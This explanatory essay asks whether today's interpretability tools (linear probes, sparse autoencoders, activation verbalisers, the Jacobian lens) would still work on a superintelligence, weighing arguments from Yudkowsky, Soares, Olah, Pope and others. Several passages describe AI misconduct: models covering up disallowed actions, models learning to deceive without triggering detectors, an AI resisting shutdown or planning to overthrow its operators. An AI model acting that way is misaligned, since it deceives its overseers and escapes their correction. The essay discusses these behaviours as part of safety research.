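# The argument that interpretability on current AI models will not transfer to superintelligence

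## What interpretability can read in a model, and what transfer would require

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations. Its more ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to reverse-engineer the algorithm a model has learned, roughly as an engineer might recover a program's source code from the finished software. Much of the interest comes from safety, because developers want a model to pursue what they intend, including in situations unlike its training. This is called alignment. A model's output is uncertain evidence of alignment, since a model can behave well in every test for reasons that would not hold elsewhere.

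A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. None exists, so researchers study current models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that what people learn this way will fail on a superintelligence, or come too late. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of such systems. Soares became MIRI's executive director in 2015 and later its president, and the two wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Chris Olah is more hopeful. He co-founded Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and has worked on interpretability since before the company existed. Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, according to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

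The two sides of this argument overlap. Yudkowsky and Soares support interpretability research, and Nanda shares much of their doubt about superintelligence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

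### Why a trained network is opaque

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic on lists of numbers. The weights are numbers that stay fixed once training ends, and the activations are numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly until the network predicts its training text well. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that result. One of their examples is a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms instead of adding the numbers and wrapping around as a person would, and researchers worked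 out this method only in retrospect.

Neurons are a network's individual units, and each contributes one number to the activations. Reading a model one neuron at a time is difficult because many neurons respond to several things. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and these patterns overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at once. Researchers call a pattern that stands for one concept a feature.

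This account is now in dispute. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the uninterpretable neurons in that early image model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense, but 99–100% did after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. Cammarata calls the general thesis a working hypothesis, and both works come from the same company, Goodfire. Even if they are right, a neuron can respond to more than one thing (one of their examples responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes), so interpreting a model still requires tools. The four tools below all start from activations.

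### Linear probes, with a worked example

A linear probe tests for a concept the researcher has chosen beforehand. The researcher collects texts with and without the concept, records the model's activations on each at one layer, and finds the direction that best separates the two groups. The probe then converts an activation into a single score.

Suppose a layer had three neurons instead of several thousand. Over texts about cats the average activation is (3, 1, 2), and over other texts it is (1, 0, 0). Subtracting one from the other gives (2, 1, 2). Call that the cat direction. Now take two new inputs. A sentence about a kitten produces the activation (2, 2, 1), and a sentence about an unpaid invoice produces (1, 2, −2). Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way: multiply them entry by entry, add up, and divide by the product of their lengths. A result of 1 means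 the same direction, 0 means perpendicular, −1 means opposite. All three vectors here have length 3, so:

- kitten: (2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2) / (3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89
- invoice: (1×2 + 2×1 − 2×2) / (3×3) = 0/9 = 0

(Probes in practice often skip the division by length and add a constant, but the idea is the same.)

The kitten sentence scores high because its activation resembles whatever distinguished the cat texts from the rest. If none of the other texts mentioned dogs, the direction could represent pets rather than cats, and a sentence about a puppy might also score 0.89. Real probes make similar errors. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests and found that they also flagged 29–42% of prompts that sounded harmful but were benign. The invoice's score of zero doesn't prove that its activation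 contains no representation of cats, because the model could also represent cats along a perpendicular direction.

A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the information, because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Researchers test for a causal connection by steering, which means pushing the activations along a direction and observing what the model does. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for detecting and steering truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that changed behaviour most.

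### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that can pick out concepts without anyone choosing them in advance. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list, sometimes with millions of entries, and training forces nearly all of them to zero. Its decoder then approximates the original vector from the few entries that remain. If the model stores concepts as overlapping patterns, with only a few active at a time, each entry should come to represent one concept. The nonzero entries give a short list of active features, each with a strength. These features have no labels, so a person or another model has to look at the texts where a feature is most active and guess what they have in common.

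The decoder rebuilds the activations imperfectly, and the features don't show what it misses. Sharkey and colleagues cite an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. When GPT-4 ran on the rebuilt activations, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features also depend on the texts used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on general web-style text tend to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts have one. So if a search finds no deception feature, the model may lack the concept, or the autoencoder may simply not have learned it. The list of features also describes only what is present in the activations at one point, not how the weights compute it.

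### Activation verbalisers

An activation verbaliser is a model trained to describe another model's activations in plain language. Earlier versions learned from questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for those answers by training two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. The other copy tries to rebuild the activation from those passages alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, on the reasoning that a description good enough to rebuild an activation from must contain much of its information. The trained pairs recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

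That reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries, and in some early runs without this step the text decayed into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. The finished verbaliser still invents things, and it may add inferences of its own. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an account of the work for general readers, gives an example in which the verbaliser attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain it. A reader can catch that kind of error by checking the original text. An invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch, because the verbaliser is itself an opaque network and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which sentence.

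### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens finds which internal directions push a model towards saying a given word. It comes from a July 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Take the activation at some layer and nudge it slightly. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and makes some words likelier, at that point in the text or later. A Jacobian is the table of numbers that gives the size of each such effect. On one text it would mix the model's general disposition to say a word with the accidents of that text, so the researchers average it over a thousand texts, which leaves one matrix J for each layer. To read an activation h, they compute

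softmax(W · norm(J h))

where norm rescales the vector, W is the model's own table for turning final activations into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is the model's whole vocabulary in ranked order, and people read the top few entries. When the researchers asked a Claude model to count to five and introspect deeply, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the readout, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

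The lens can only output single tokens, the words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a concept with no short name may not show up at all. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three relate. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers cannot make sense of some later ones. They also found that well-practised, automatic computations can bypass the directions the lens reads. Partly for that reason, they do not claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring a model's alignment.

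### Four things that could carry over

People who ask whether interpretability will transfer to a superintelligence may mean a particular finding, a trained tool, a method for building tools, or general knowledge about how networks represent things, and the evidence differs for each.

Suppose a team finds a direction in its current model that represents "deception". The direction is a list of numbers, and the list may be the wrong length for another model. For example, two of the models Tsatsos studied have activations 3,584 and 5,120 numbers long. Even when the lengths match, there is no reason to expect the same position to mean the same thing in models trained separately. Tsatsos cites earlier work in which directions for detecting deliberately backdoored models worked across models built from the same base, but not across different bases.

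Probes transfer better within a model family. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to successors trained from those bases. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17° to 35° (a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.82), but the probes still worked. Their AUC, the chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, never fell by more than 0.015. Findings have to be translated between families. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit a linear map from one model's activations to another's, and the translated probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. This is evidence that different networks arrange familiar concepts in similar ways. But fitting the map requires activations from the new model, and the three models were of roughly one generation, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The experiment also doesn't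 show whether translation works for a concept that only the stronger model has.

A sparse autoencoder can still work on a modified model even when the old labels for its features no longer fit. Tsatsos describes a study that applied autoencoders trained on base models to the chat models built from them. They reconstructed the chat activations only 7–8% worse, but the features fired in different patterns, so someone relying on the old labels could misread them. Reconstruction quality can also vary between models. An autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B did almost as well on the chat version as one trained from scratch on that version, while another for Google's small Gemma model reconstructed the chat activations poorly. Anyone can detect poor reconstruction by measuring the error, but detecting that a probe has failed requires fresh labelled examples.

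If an interpretability tool fails on a new model, the method used to build it may still work, so researchers can build the tool again. The Jacobian lens, for example, needs separate matrices for each model, but the same procedure produces them for Claude and for open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise trained a separate verbaliser for each of three Claude models, though they saw signs, which they did not study carefully, that one verbaliser works across variants of the same model. Rebuilding requires time and access to the new model. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of verbaliser training took a day and a half on sixteen high-end chips. Relying on rebuilding therefore assumes that the new model can't do serious harm before the new tool is ready.

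A method can also fail to transfer. Probes need examples that someone can label correctly, which may be impossible if the question is whether a superintelligence's plan is deceptive. The verbaliser starts out as a copy of the model it describes, so a verbaliser built for a superintelligence with the current recipe would itself be made from a superintelligence. If either method failed, general knowledge could still hold and suggest a replacement. The Jacobian lens, for example, replaced the logit lens, which applied the model's final step directly to earlier layers as though every layer used the same coordinates. This produced nonsense in the earlier layers. Researchers kept the underlying idea, which was sound, that activations can be decoded into the model's own vocabulary, and corrected for the change of coordinates.

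General knowledge about how models represent concepts might not transfer either. Probes and sparse autoencoders both assume that concepts correspond to directions, and Sharkey and colleagues report that this is true of many concepts but, in some models, not all. If a superintelligence stored the concepts that matter in some other form, both tools would fail even if researchers rebuilt them for that system. A verbaliser doesn't make this assumption and might still work. Relying on knowledge from earlier models could also make researchers too pessimistic. If Cammarata's argument about superposition is right, they spent years applying a belief about representation from one early image model to much larger networks, and so overestimated how hard those networks were to read.

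## Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect the tools to fail

Yudkowsky set out most of his case in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that the first AI much smarter than people will kill everyone. He thinks the problem could be solved with a hundred years and unlimited retries, which would show people which ideas work. But he expects the first serious failure to leave nobody alive to try again, so every method, including interpretability, has to work on a system more dangerous than any its developers have practised on.

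Four items on the list bear directly on reading an AI's thoughts, and only one of them is mainly about transfer.

The simplest complaint is that interpretability researchers cannot answer the most important question. They could draw graphs of where a layer directs its attention, but Yudkowsky wanted to know, "So was it planning how to kill us or not?" He had made a similar complaint in a chat conversation in September 2021, predicting that Olah would get far too little done, far too late, though he also called Olah exceptional for attempting work that might lead to anything important. The complaint was about the tools of the time and is now dated. Anthropic's interpretability team now investigates real misbehaviour by AI models, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, and Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.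 That is close to Yudkowsky's question, although the models are far weaker than the ones he worries about.

Yudkowsky also argues that even if the tools caught a medium-strength system plotting, that wouldn't show anyone how to build a stronger system that doesn't plot. A careful developer might refuse to run the system, but a less careful one would build its own two years later. This argument would hold even if the tools transferred perfectly to superintelligence. It depends partly on politics, since proof that a model was plotting might persuade governments or rival developers to stop. Yudkowsky replies that restraint only delays the outcome unless progress in both hardware and software halts worldwide.

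Developers could try to use a detector to build an aligned model by retraining the model until the detector stops flagging it. Yudkowsky objects that this rewards both more aligned thoughts and unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) found that training against a deception detector can produce either an honest model or one that still deceives without triggering the detector. This problem can arise even on the model the detector was built for, so perfect transfer wouldn't remove it. A developer can reduce the pressure to evade detection by keeping the detector out of training and using it only as a final check. But then the developer would learn from a bad result only that something is wrong, not how to fix it, which was the previous objection.

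The claim that an AI's concepts are alien does concern transfer. Yudkowsky wrote of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, that even someone who could see what its numbers represent would very likely find nothing that translates well into human thinking. If that were true of a superintelligence, researchers could not collect examples of its concepts to train a probe, and a verbaliser could not put those concepts into words. The claim looks too strong for current language models, since Sadeghi and Becker could translate probes from one model to another, but they tested only concepts that people already have. Olah thinks stronger models may be easier to interpret, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to be harder.

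Yudkowsky also has a more general reason to distrust tests on weak systems, which is that many problems won't appear in them. One such problem is an AI that changes its behaviour to look aligned. If we know nothing else, he suggests, we might guess that this one falls in the middle of the order in which problems appear, so about half of them will show up only later. Lindsey reports that AI systems have already tried to cover up disallowed actions. If that counts as an early case, half the list is still to come. The fraction is a guess from ignorance, so I wouldn't put much weight on it, but

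 the consequence for interpretability is clear enough: researchers can check a tool only against failures that some existing model exhibits. They can produce failures deliberately, as with the backdoored models mentioned earlier. Yudkowsky replies that they would have to foresee every dangerous problem and reproduce it in a form close enough to the real one for the solution to carry over.

### The sharp left turn

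Soares gave the reason for expecting the change to be abrupt. In *A central AI alignment problem* (mid-2022), he predicts that some developer's AI will at some point start to generalise far beyond its training, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that its alignment will not generalise with it. He calls this the sharp left turn.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection optimised apes for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well they and their relatives pass on their genes. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their environment these drives served fitness well. Their descendants became clever enough to understand fitness but didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

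Soares explains the asymmetry by arguing that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so systems with very different training tend to converge on general competence. Their goals don't converge in the same way on the ones developers want, because a competent thinker can pursue almost any goal. And since a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, training that taught a weaker system to accept shutdown may stop working. This can happen without the AI rewriting itself, just as humans far outstrip chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains.

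Soares admits that the prediction is hard to test in advance. He expects models to do well on questions about morality before the turn, so good answers don't count against the prediction, and he thinks most of the early evidence is already available. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could an AI that passed certain thresholds of ability without a turn. He doesn't specify those thresholds, but he hopes to recognise them.

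### Scanning the brains of mammals

In a companion post, Soares considers a plan much like an activation verbaliser. Developers would train a second system alongside the main AI to report what the AI knows, including when it starts to contemplate deception. Soares compares this to researchers scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The researchers decode the visual cortex and can tell fairly well what an animal is seeing. Their tools still work when primates evolve. Then one lineage develops an internal language and abstract concepts, and tools for decoding vision are little help in reading a thought about topology.

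The example is less threatening for language models than it sounds, because they learn from human writing and so start with human language and human topology. Only a leap to concepts that people don't have would matter. The researchers in the story also never build a new scanner.

Soares objects that a system able to decode an alien mind might have to be so capable that it had gone through a sharp left turn itself. Its developers would then have to know that it was reporting honestly, which is the kind of question they built it to answer. This is a real difficulty for verbalisers, which start out as copies of the models they describe. A linear probe needs almost no ability of its own, but nobody knows whether anything so simple could recognise a new kind of plan.

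Soares also doubts that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, will produce all the important gains. Much of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes, and he expects an AI to pick up abilities in a similar way. Developers might then be unable to train away a bad thought easily or quickly. If the weights stay fixed, an interpretability tool fitted to them still reads the same layers, but researchers have checked it only on the inputs they had. An AI that works for months from its own notes generates new inputs, and nobody has checked the tool on those.

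Soares considers John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions one of the few plans that attack the real problem. Wentworth hypothesizes that facts about the world largely determine which concepts are useful, and that people could therefore come to understand even an alien mind's concepts. If he is right, general knowledge about concepts could transfer even when particular tools did not. Soares thinks the hypothesis is wrong in the way that matters, but he does not argue for this in the post.

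The post also contains an imagined exchange with Nanda, in which Soares wrote both parts. He says that interpretability would solve the hard problems only if three things were true:

- the tools still work on fairly difficult concepts after the turn;
- the AI's architecture makes it unusually easy to aim at a concept of the developers' choosing;
- the tools provide a deep enough understanding to do the aiming.

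Soares is sceptical of all three, but only the first concerns transfer. The other two relate to Yudkowsky's point that reading a system is different from knowing how to build a better one. They are also conditions for interpretability to succeed more or less on its own. Soares "full-throatedly" endorses putting more effort into interpretability, but he expects it to play a smaller part by strengthening some other plan. Nanda, who has his own doubts about superintelligence, could accept much of this.

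In 2022, Soares objected to the field's choice of targets. He thought researchers were aiming for results they could achieve without ever understanding an artificial mind well enough to reshape it. Nanda's and Lindsey's teams later shifted towards nearer-term uses, which makes sense if current models already misbehave but does not address his objection.

### A debugged thought and a lost submersible

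In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares recall a conversation with a large philanthropic foundation a decade earlier. They told it to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way to, and they would still give that advice.

They also describe a demonstration by Transluce, an independent research lab, that delighted Yudkowsky. Language models at the time tended to say that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce's researchers had recorded which texts most strongly activated each position in a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When the small model made this mistake, some of the positions most active on the word "bigger" had summaries about the September 11 attacks, dates in general or Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11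 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer.

Yudkowsky applauded hard when researchers found a faulty influence among a language model's numbers and removed it, which he had never seen anyone do before. But he noted that the same fault in a five-line Python program would have been trivial to fix, and that knowing roughly what millions of positions relate to is different from knowing everything about one of them. He and Soares contrast this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, whose engineers could have explained exactly what each number meant. They guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be for the big problems, and they doubt the field will catch up while each generation of models is so much more complex than the last.

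They give no method for this guess, and it doesn't show whether the field will be too late. If progress doubled every year, a field at 1/50th would need a little under six years and a field at 1/5,000th a little over twelve. Deep Blue may also be too strict a standard, since Transluce's researchers corrected the error without fully understanding any of those numbers.

*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, also from the book's resources, compares AI developers to OceanGate, which took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic in a carbon-fibre submersible. When people warned that the hull would fail, the company pointed to its acoustic sensors and strain gauges. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang during an ascent, and the measurements showed a permanent change in hull strain. Nobody at OceanGate treated it as an emergency. A few more deep dives went fine,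 but in June 2023 the submersible imploded, killing everyone aboard.

The instruments on OceanGate's submersible worked, but the company had no theory of which readings meant danger. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers have no theory of how an AI's drives will change as it gets smarter, so accurate readings might not help them even if the tools transferred perfectly. The comparison fits some tools better than others. Strain measurements mean little without a theory of carbon fibre, but a true report that a model plans to mislead its operators needs much less interpretation. A better theory might not have saved the submersible, since OceanGate fired its director of marine operations after he warned in 2018 that monitoring wasn't enough.

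### Does human evolution predict a turn?

Soares's case for an abrupt change relies heavily on the precedent of human evolution. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this precedent has no bearing on AI. For most of evolution, whatever an animal learned died with it, and only its genes carried over. Pope estimates that a human brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On this account, humans advanced abruptly because culture removed the bottleneck on passing learning between generations.

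AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model. Pope points out that OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power or less. He also rejects the lesson about alignment, because each human generation learns afresh from different experiences. Ancient and modern humans are therefore more like two separate training runs than like one model trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one.

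Yudkowsky had anticipated this kind of reply. He wrote that natural selection is the only case anyone has seen of an optimisation process producing general intelligence, so people should hesitate to dismiss it. But Pope's argument is stronger here, because a single case is weak evidence once someone has explained it by a mechanism that AI training lacks.

Pope still thinks AI could improve very fast, either by contributing to AI research or by gathering its own training data. He expects most alignment techniques to keep working after such jumps. The one major exception is techniques that depend on a model's internal structure, such as mechanistic interpretability. His example is that image networks and language models of different designs need different tools. So even a critic who rejects the evolutionary case for a sharp left turn expects interpretability to transfer worse than other methods.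 A new design is a milder threat than the one Soares describes, because developers know when they have adopted it and can rebuild their tools before release. That would be harder if AIs were doing the research and changing designs frequently.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he defends part of Soares's conclusion. He thinks Pope explains how humans pass on ideas but neglects how they judge which ideas make sense and build on them. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. An AI that could do this in every field would keep developing concepts and finding options that its training never covered. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains. This argument supports Soares's claim about gains from outside training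 without assuming that natural selection is like gradient descent.

The argument doesn't require the change to happen overnight. Byrnes thinks it will probably be more gradual than a single training run, and he mentions a transition of perhaps a couple of years. He also counts interpretability among the advantages that AI developers have over evolution, especially for supervising a system while it runs. He has less faith in tests before release, because a system that keeps learning may later develop concepts that the tests didn't cover.

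### Would a gradual rise leave time to update the tools?

Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2021 that AI might spend a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence, though he wasn't sure this would help. It would at least let researchers rebuild their tools for each new model. Rebuilding can be quick, as with the verbaliser that took a day and a half to train. Checking the result takes longer, because a probe's failure can go unnoticed until someone tests it on new labelled examples. Small unnoticed losses would also add up. A tool that lost 5% of its accuracy with each generation of models would keep about 60% of its original accuracy after ten generations.

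Even steady progress can greatly change what people can monitor. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers who had relied on that written reasoning would need activation-reading tools sooner than they had planned. Byrnes expects developers to waste much of whatever time a gradual transition gives them.

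A smooth rise in ability can also lead to a sudden change in behaviour. Yudkowsky argues that an AI first seriously considers overthrowing its operators when it expects to succeed. If its chance of success rose slowly from 1% to 90%, it might have no reason to form such a plan until near the end. Until then, researchers could test their detectors only on staged plans. Slower progress would give them time to stage more plans, but the first real plan would still come from an AI that expected to succeed.

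## Olah's reply: stronger models may be easier to read

Yudkowsky and Soares expect interpretability to get harder as AI gets smarter, but Chris Olah has suggested that it might get easier first. Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long exchanges with Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Olah replied that the account was pretty accurate.

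Olah hoped to turn a neural network into code that people could read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. Gabriel Goh, who worked on his team, took "faithful" to mean that the readable version could replace the original with no loss of accuracy. Whether anyone could do this for a powerful AI depends on how the difficulty grows, and Olah drew a rough curve of what he expected:

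- Simple models are easy to read. A linear regression multiplies each input by a coefficient, and the coefficients show how much each input counts.
- Somewhat stronger models are confusing. They lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled ones that don't quite track the real thing.
- Stronger models become easier again, because they have room for crisp concepts. Olah had found the image model InceptionV1 easier to read than the weaker AlexNet.
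- Beyond roughly human level, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien, and readability falls.

The last stage partly supports the sceptics, because a superintelligence would be far beyond human level, where the curve is falling. Olah didn't say how steeply it falls. He and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about the earlier stages. Yudkowsky thought even GPT-3's concepts would very likely be alien, whereas Olah expected models to become more readable until they were about as capable as people.

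Hubinger suspected that readability falls only for a person working alone, and that a person with AI assistance might keep up. Soares's objection applies here, since someone would have to know that the assistant was reporting honestly. Olah guessed that AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, must have concepts that human players lack, but he hoped that people could still understand them with effort. He expected readability to decline in this way, with concepts that are very useful to anyone who masters them but take more and more work to master.

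Olah later wrote that he had made the curve for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition that may or may not be true, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He still saw a trend in some models, but his observations weren't rigorous or systematic. He also thought language models were hard to read mainly because of superposition, which made them quite different from image models. In 2019 he had already accepted that his approach might stall and not help with more powerful systems. But he warned critics against moving the goalposts, because in 2013 many people had thought really understanding image models was impossible.

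Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in his review of Hubinger's post. A network may be hard to read even if it uses concepts that are easy to understand. People easily understand human concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from a brain's wiring and chemistry.

### Thoughts that people cannot think

An interviewer asked Olah in 2021 whether a superhuman system might do things too complex for people to understand. Olah said that image models were already better than he was at telling dog breeds apart, and that he had learned from studying them. He also borrowed an argument from the designer Bret Victor. The mathematician Richard Hamming had suggested that there may be thoughts human brains can't think, just as there are sounds human ears can't hear. Victor replied that people can connect a microphone to an oscilloscope and see the sounds they can't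 hear. Olah hoped that interpretability tools could do the same for concepts.

The comparison assumes that alien concepts resemble familiar ones the way ultrasound resembles audible sound. Ultrasound is the same kind of vibration at a higher frequency, so engineers can test an instrument on audible sound and then trust its ultrasound readings. Nobody knows whether alien concepts extend human ones in a similar way.

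Olah accepted that there might be a threshold beyond which people couldn't follow a system's thoughts at all. He also had a more modest goal in case full understanding failed: detecting whether a model was being manipulative at a given moment. This could be possible even if most of the model's thinking were alien. For example, an AI might design a drug using chemistry nobody understands while hiding the drug's side effects, and people could still recognize the hiding because it is a familiar concept.

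Olah worried more about scale. A circuit is a set of connected features that together compute something, and the largest one anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 weights. The largest language models had hundreds of billions, at least two million times as many. A network may contain many copies of one mechanism, which reduces the work of understanding it. Olah's team had simplified the circuits that detect curves about fiftyfold by treating detectors for different angles as copies. But even if a whole language model could be simplified fiftyfold, it would still be at least 40,000 times as large as the largest circuit understood.

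He also worried about neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A larger model has more neurons, but it also has more concepts worth storing, so he didn't know whether the problem would go away in larger models. Something important might be spread so thinly over the neurons that nobody would notice it by looking at them one by one. He put his optimism at perhaps "greater than 50%" and said he was probably slightly delusional.

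### Does scale make models more readable?

Olah's example of improving readability ended with InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) started from the same model in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They compared nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million weights, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. They picked 84 units at random from each model. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then guessed which of two new images activated it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

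With real photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on every model, compared with 50% for guessing. No model was easier to read than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder. When the researchers made the new images a little less extreme for two of the models, scores dropped sharply, so the 80% scores had greatly overstated how well people understood the units. However, in the two models trained on the most images, later layers were more readable than earlier ones, which gives Olah's view some support.

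The study tested single units, so it would have missed crisp concepts spread across many units. Cammarata's later work also casts doubt on scale as the explanation, because he credits better architecture instead. Zimmermann and colleagues had found that neither scale nor architecture made a practical difference, so the two results conflict about architecture.

There is some evidence for the curve in language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, including Olah, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more of its features across languages than a smaller model did. A weak model might learn "small" and its French equivalent separately, while a stronger one recognises a single concept. This fits the move from muddled concepts to crisp ones. But the comparison covers only two models, and a feature shared across languages isn't necessarily one that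 people can interpret.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation disposes a model to say. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, its inventors tested whether changing a concept in the activations would change the model's answer. They gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how much of the activation lay along the spider direction and how much along the ant direction, and swapped the two amounts. For example, an activation with five units of spider and one of ant would end up with one of spider and five of ant, and the rest of the activation would stay the same. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

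On 50 prompts that required an unspoken step like this, swapping the step produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the unspoken step took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of its depth. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, cites this as evidence against the explanation that the spider direction simply contains some of the direction for "8", and calls the swapping experiments compelling.

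A single swap can also change the answers to several kinds of question. Replacing France with China changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model named. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected before the swap, especially numbers.

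In another experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. When they added the direction for "lightning" while the model read the question, it reported lightning. It named the injected concept in most trials.

The lens can also show the results of abilities few people have. When Claude read a protein as a raw sequence of amino acids, the lens showed words for the protein's biological function. A person couldn't easily have identified the function by eye, but can understand the result.

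All this supports Olah's claim that strong models have some crisp, readable concepts. It is much weaker evidence on whether readability rises with strength. Success rates rose from Haiku to Sonnet but not from Sonnet to Opus, and the researchers don't know how the structure they found depends on model size. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the older logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at every layer of the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 layers of the next size up. Small models may lack the organisation the Jacobian lens depends on, as Olah's curve might suggest, or the newer lens may have no advantage on them.

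### Concepts without words

The swapping experiments used concepts such as "spider" and "France", which have short, familiar names. Superintelligence could have concepts with no name, and a tool that reports in existing words might miss them or report the nearest familiar concept. The tool's output can be ambiguous even when a word exists. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of photoperiodism, the way organisms respond to the length of the day. If the lens shows only "photo", a reader can't tell whether the model is representing photoperiodism or another concept whose name starts with "photo".

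Much of a model's activity lies outside what the lens can express. Combinations of a few word directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. To test how much the rest mattered, the researchers estimated the direction for each unspoken step without using the lens, then split it into a part the lens could express and a part it couldn't. Swapping the expressible part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, although it usually made up only 10–15% of the direction. Swapping the other part worked in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from influencing the expressible part later in the network.

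For these questions, the model's reasoning seems to pass mostly through concepts it could put into words. But every question had a familiar unspoken step and a familiar answer, so the experiment can't show whether a model would also use existing words to reason with a new concept.

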